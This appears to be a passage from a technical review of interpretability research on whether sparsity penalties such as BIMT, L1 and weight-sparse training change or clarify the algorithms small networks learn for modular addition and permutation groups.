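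| Characters added | Correct answer | Best wrong answer | Margin divided by the correct answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Standard × sign | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Standard and sign | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Standard and standard × sign | 6 | 0 | 1.00 |

The two three-dimensional irreps complement each other well because the standard irrep gives its highest wrong scores to answers one swap away from the correct one, and the other gives those answers its lowest score. Together they come within about 4 percent of the best possible ratio, 24/23. Adding the sign would lower the scores of the 12 answers with the wrong sign but wouldn't increase the margin.

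With equal weights, this version predicts the same logit for all 12 answers c that have the wrong sign. Multiplying an irrep by the sign, which Durham University's *Character theory* calls twisting, negates the character on odd permutations and leaves it unchanged on even ones, so the two characters cancel for those answers. If the 12 logits differ, the network weights the irreps unequally or uses some other method.

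In S₄, but not in S₅, the double swaps and the identity form a normal subgroup, so a network trained on S₄ could also work in two steps. It would first use the cosets of the inputs to find which of the subgroup's six cosets contains the product, which they are enough to determine, and then choose among the four permutations in that coset. This method would need features from the two-dimensional irrep. Neuron 14 couldn't help with the first step because its values cancel within every coset. Measuring the two-dimensional irrep's share of the embedding would be a quick first test.

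### The undecoded hidden layers

For S₄, Liu and colleagues do not report hidden-neuron activity, a fit to the logits or the removal of any modules. The drawing shows which neurons have strong connections, but not what those neurons compute.

So the network gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained one would, and its features are of a known kind, but it is not known whether it takes the same steps. Its embedding has no complete three-dimensional irrep, so it could multiply matrices only approximately or use partial matrices. The comparison circuit is a better candidate because it needs fewer functions, and the observed mixture would fit two such circuits that each use a different irrep. But two complete circuits would need 10 embedding neurons, or 11 with the sign, so at least one would have to be incomplete.

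If the first hidden layer contains a comparison circuit, the inputs to its neurons should have the form that Wu and colleagues described, with the same v throughout the circuit. The second hidden layer would need a separate explanation, because the S₅ networks that researchers have decoded have only one hidden layer.

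## Does pressure toward sparsity change algorithms in other experiments, and does it make them easier to read?

Several experiments have found smaller circuits in networks trained to be sparse, but few could show whether sparsity had changed the algorithm. That requires working out the ordinary network's algorithm as well, and researchers usually turn to sparse networks because ordinary ones are hard to decode.

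### How much more modular the wiring becomes

On the two group tasks, the measured benefit of BIMT is a higher modularity score. Newman's method divides a network's neurons into groups and calculates

Q = Σ [W_g/W − (S_g/2W)²],

with the sum running over the groups. W is the total strength of all connections and W_g is the strength of those inside group g. S_g adds up the connections at every neuron in the group, so it counts the internal ones twice. The squared term is the share of connections that would fall inside the group by chance. The method looks for the grouping with the highest Q. If a network consists of n equally strong groups with no connections between them, that grouping scores 1 − 1/n, which is about 0.67 for three groups.

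Side by side, the scores that Liu and colleagues report for the two tasks are, with their spread over five random seeds:

| Task | No penalty | L1 alone | BIMT | Accuracy of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 59 | 0.194 ± 0.028 | 0.435 ± 0.028 | 0.535 ± 0.027 | 100.0% |
| Permutations of four objects | 0.129 ± 0.012 | 0.371 ± 0.031 | 0.634 ± 0.043 | 100.0% |

The formula doesn't use neuron positions, so reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the score. BIMT's lead over L1 must therefore reflect a difference in the weights beyond a tidier layout. But the score measures wiring, not what the neurons compute, and Liu and colleagues did not report the algorithms behind the first two columns.

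Some of BIMT's lead over L1 could come from a stronger penalty. Under BIMT, two neurons at random positions in neighbouring rows are about 1.17 apart on average, while setting A = 0 reduces every length to 0.5. If the L1 networks used the same λ and row spacing, their weights started with less than half the penalty on average.

Sparsity can also raise the score without any meaningful structure. Six neurons joined in three separate pairs score 0.67, as much as three large modules. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), which uses a related measure, points out that any unevenness in the weights can have this effect. It therefore compares each network with versions whose weights are randomly shuffled within each layer. In one experiment on random data, an earlier study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), found that pruning made networks easier to divide into clusters,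 but they were no easier to divide than random networks with the same distribution of weights. A similar shuffle of the BIMT and L1 networks would show how much of their scores comes from sparsity alone.

A modularity score is easier to interpret when the task has known parts. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. A network can keep the four inputs separate throughout, or mix them and separate them later. Adding noise of constant strength to the neurons, which is equivalent to an L2 penalty, led to mixing, while noise that grew with a neuron's activity led to four separate modules.

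These two solutions take different steps, so here the training method did change the algorithm. Qian and colleagues also found that networks that start out modular extrapolate better. Addition modulo 59 can't test extrapolation, because it has no inputs outside the table, and the task doesn't determine how many modules a network should have.

BIMT may have a drawback that the accuracy column does not show. On one of the formulas that Liu and colleagues tested, it raised the loss about tenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013. For the group tasks they report only accuracy, which would not reveal smaller margins.

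### An independent test on handwritten digits

Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether BIMT helps an automatic search for circuits. He trained one perceptron to recognize handwritten digits with each of the five methods that Liu and colleagues compared on formulas, from no penalty to full BIMT.

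The search was meant to find the neurons that detect circles. It ran the network on a 3 and an 8, then copied the activity of single neurons from the run on the 8 into the run on the 3. Neurons that brought the logits closest to those for the 8 became part of the circuit. The search also used pairs of a 5 and a 6 to find circle detectors, and pairs such as a 9 and a 4 to find neurons that detect straight lines.

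Nainani then measured how far the circuit's logits were from those of the complete network, and what share of the possible connections was missing from the circuit:

| Training | Circles: logit difference | Circles: sparsity | Lines: logit difference | Lines: sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 86.4% | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.4% |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 95.5% | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 95.6% |
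| L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 96.3% | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 95.8% |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 98.2% | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 98.1% |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 98.6% | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 98.4% |

BIMT had the best result in every column, but most of the improvement in the logits came from L1. For straight lines, L1 alone did almost as well as BIMT. The distance term mattered more for sparsity. Circuits from L1 networks kept about 4.5 percent of the connections, and adding the distance term cut this to less than 2 percent. The search was barely faster with BIMT, taking 93.8 seconds for circles versus 95.4 without a penalty.

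The error ranges come from resampling the images 50 times. Only one network was trained per method, so the ranges don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs, and BIMT's drawings are known to be sensitive to the random seed. The sparsity figures also reflect the networks more than the circuits. Without a penalty, sparsity was the same for both tasks, which suggests that it depended mainly on how many neurons the search was set to keep.

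Nainani's results support the claim that penalized networks are easier to search, at least for small perceptrons that classify images. The results don't show whether the penalty changes the algorithms, because Nainani did not work out what the neurons in any of the five networks compute. Neurons that separate an 8 from a 3, for example, might not detect circles. Nainani warns that a very sparse network might use the same neurons for unrelated features, which would make a small circuit harder to understand.

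### Adding digits with sparse attention

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct comparison in a small experiment in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They trained two four-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to add two-digit numbers. One used ordinary attention, and the other had a penalty on the number of links between positions in the text.

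Ordinary attention gives every position some weight, so a little information can flow along every link. Draye and colleagues gave each link a gate that is either open or closed. The probability that the gate from position j to position i is open is σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where q and k are vectors computed from the two positions and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected number of open gates.

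Both transformers added correctly. In the ordinary one, information about each digit spread over all positions. In the sparse one, each digit of the answer first attended to the two digits above it, as in addition on paper. The second layer then attended to the carry, but only when there was one. For 47 + 38, the tens digit would depend on the 4, the 3 and the carry from 7 + 8.

The penalty clearly changed how the network moves information between positions. It is less clear whether the penalty also changed the procedure, because Draye and colleagues compared attention patterns and did not decode the ordinary transformer. The ordinary transformer could also have added digits and carries while spreading the intermediate results over many positions.

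*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) found that an ordinarily trained transformer learned each digit of a five-digit sum semi-independently. According to Muşat, related work by Quirke and Barez found parallel streams for the digits, with different algorithms at different positions. A transformer can therefore learn to work digit by digit without a sparsity penalty, although these transformers differed from the one Draye and colleagues trained.

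In their main experiments, Draye and colleagues applied the penalty to already trained language models. Further training raised the penalty automatically as long as the prediction loss stayed near a set target. Afterward, GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, used 0.22 percent of its attention links, and its loss had risen from 3.48 to about 3.50. The sparse version needed nine attention heads to copy a letter from earlier in a text, compared with 61 in the original. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse versions' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than the originals'.

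Because the sparse GPT-2 started from the original, each of its parts can be matched with its counterpart in the original. Draye and colleagues ranked the heads by importance on two tasks, including predicting a number larger than an earlier number in the sentence. About 40 to 50 percent of the top heads were the same in both versions. Within matching heads, only 5 to 10 percent of the strongest links were the same, compared with 2 to 5 percent for heads paired at random. They conclude that sparse training reorganized the computation rather than just removing unimportant links.

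That conclusion fits the numbers, but a network can reorganize a computation without replacing its algorithm. A different head can perform the same function, just as a length-penalized network could use other frequencies and still add waves. It would also help to know how much the heads change when GPT-2 trains for the same 1.2 million steps without the penalty.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

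Removing weights comes closer to what BIMT does. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. The share they kept shrank gradually during the first half of training, down to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. This method fixes the number of nonzero weights in advance, whereas an L1 penalty shrinks weights, and how many remain depends on training.

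Gao and colleagues used 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of parts that still did the task well when every other part was fixed at its average activity. At the same loss on the tasks, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing just the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

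Some of these circuits are small enough to describe completely. The one for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, a second identifies its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines how many square brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Because the average shrinks as the text gets longer, this explanation predicts that a long nested list will make the model close one bracket instead of two. The model did make this mistake on such a list.

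The same trick also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a sparse network can reveal something about an ordinary one. It suggests that both rely on a similar average, but it doesn't show that they use the same circuit, since other ways of counting brackets could also fail on long lists.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one that was already trained, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. The same method had a weaker effect in a second example, which involved deciding whether a line of code should end in a colon. The researchers call these results preliminary. The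 training also rewarded the sparse model for matching the ordinary one, so the match doesn't show that two separately trained models would agree.

For addition modulo 59, a bridge between separately trained networks could fail even if they use the same algorithm. Waves of different frequencies are orthogonal, so no linear map can turn an embedding with frequencies 3 and 17 into one with frequencies 5 and 20. A fair bridge would first have to relabel the numbers, and a single relabelling may not match all the frequencies at once.

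A small circuit can also work differently from the model it came from. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues and presents evidence that the circuits do not reflect the models' "true computations". Gao and colleagues say that fixing the removed parts at their average is an imperfect test. The remaining parts might solve the task in a way that the complete model doesn't use.

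One version of this problem affects group tasks less. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* notes that a component can have different functions on different inputs, so studying one narrow task can give a misleading picture of what the component does. A network that adds modulo 59 has only one task, and researchers can check a proposed circuit on all 3,481 input pairs.

Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors are built for dense matrices. Making the weights sparser at a fixed model size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. BIMT's group tasks are small enough to avoid this problem.

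### Modular addition under other penalties

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained perceptrons on 40 percent of the table for addition modulo 97, with an L1, L2 or nuclear norm penalty. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and penalizing it favours matrices of low rank. All three penalties led to grokking.

Notsawo and colleagues also proved a general result about how long grokking takes. If the penalty is weak enough, training first fits the data with weights close to where they started. The penalty then slowly moves the weights towards the solution with the smallest penalty among those that fit. The number of steps in this second phase is proportional to 1/(αβ), where α is the learning rate and β is the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is too strong, the network may never fit the data at all.

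This could explain why the transformers of Nanda and colleagues failed to generalize under L1, though they also differed from the perceptrons in design. The choice of penalty also affected the final weights. Under L1, their L2 norm grew even as the perceptrons generalized. But accuracy and weight norms don't show whether a network has learned waves, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the algorithm changed or only the weights did.

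A network can answer correctly without using waves. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), the source of Morwani and colleagues' theorem, constructs a network that is a lookup table. It has two neurons for every pair of inputs, which would be 6,962 neurons for p = 59, and each neuron's weights contain all frequencies equally.

Each of these neurons has only three nonzero weights, so any one of them would look very sparse if drawn. But an L1 penalty should disfavour the whole network because it has nearly 21,000 nonzero weights, while a circle in an embedding has an L1 size of about 75 if its radius is 1. The length-penalized networks' perfect accuracy on new pairs also rules out such a table.

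When the same researchers trained networks with the penalty from their theorem, which adds up the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, they did find the predicted features. On S₅, a network with 2,000 squaring neurons learned features based on irreps, and its margin approached the theoretical maximum. Changing the penalty therefore doesn't necessarily take a network away from the known group features. However, within each neuron this penalty depends only on the length of the weight vector, like L2, so unlike L1 it doesn't favor setting individual weights to zero.

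Even ordinary training can include an implicit penalty. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) studies modular addition with a tiny L∞ penalty, which depends only on the largest weight, because AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay, implicitly limits the largest weight. An "unpenalized" network used as a baseline for a length-penalized one may therefore still be under a different pressure.

A simple calculation shows what such pressures could do to the waves. Suppose a list of weights, one for each number modulo 59, has to contain a given amount of one frequency, and nothing else about the list matters:

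| Penalty | Cheapest shape |
|---|---|
| L2 | A pure cosine |
| L∞ | A square wave, with every weight at the same positive or negative limit |
| L1 | A spike at the number where the cosine is highest |

The L∞ case might help explain the nearly square waves in Swaroop's networks, in addition to the advantage square waves have with ReLU. The L1 case can't hold exactly in a working addition network, because a spike identifies one number and treats the other 58 alike. But L1 might still make waves more peaked than weight decay does. As with square waves, the extra frequencies would come from the waves' shape and not from a new algorithm.

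The number of frequencies would be a more useful measurement. In the recurrent networks that Rangamani trained, the rank of the main weight matrices was always twice the number of significant frequencies, because each frequency requires a cosine and a sine. A nuclear norm penalty therefore acts almost directly on the number of frequencies, while an L1 penalty also depends on how the waves line up with the neurons. Rangamani did not determine which features of training keep the number of frequencies small. Training the same perceptron under each penalty, with several strengths and seeds, would show whether L1 reduces the number of frequencies or only moves them onto fewer neurons.
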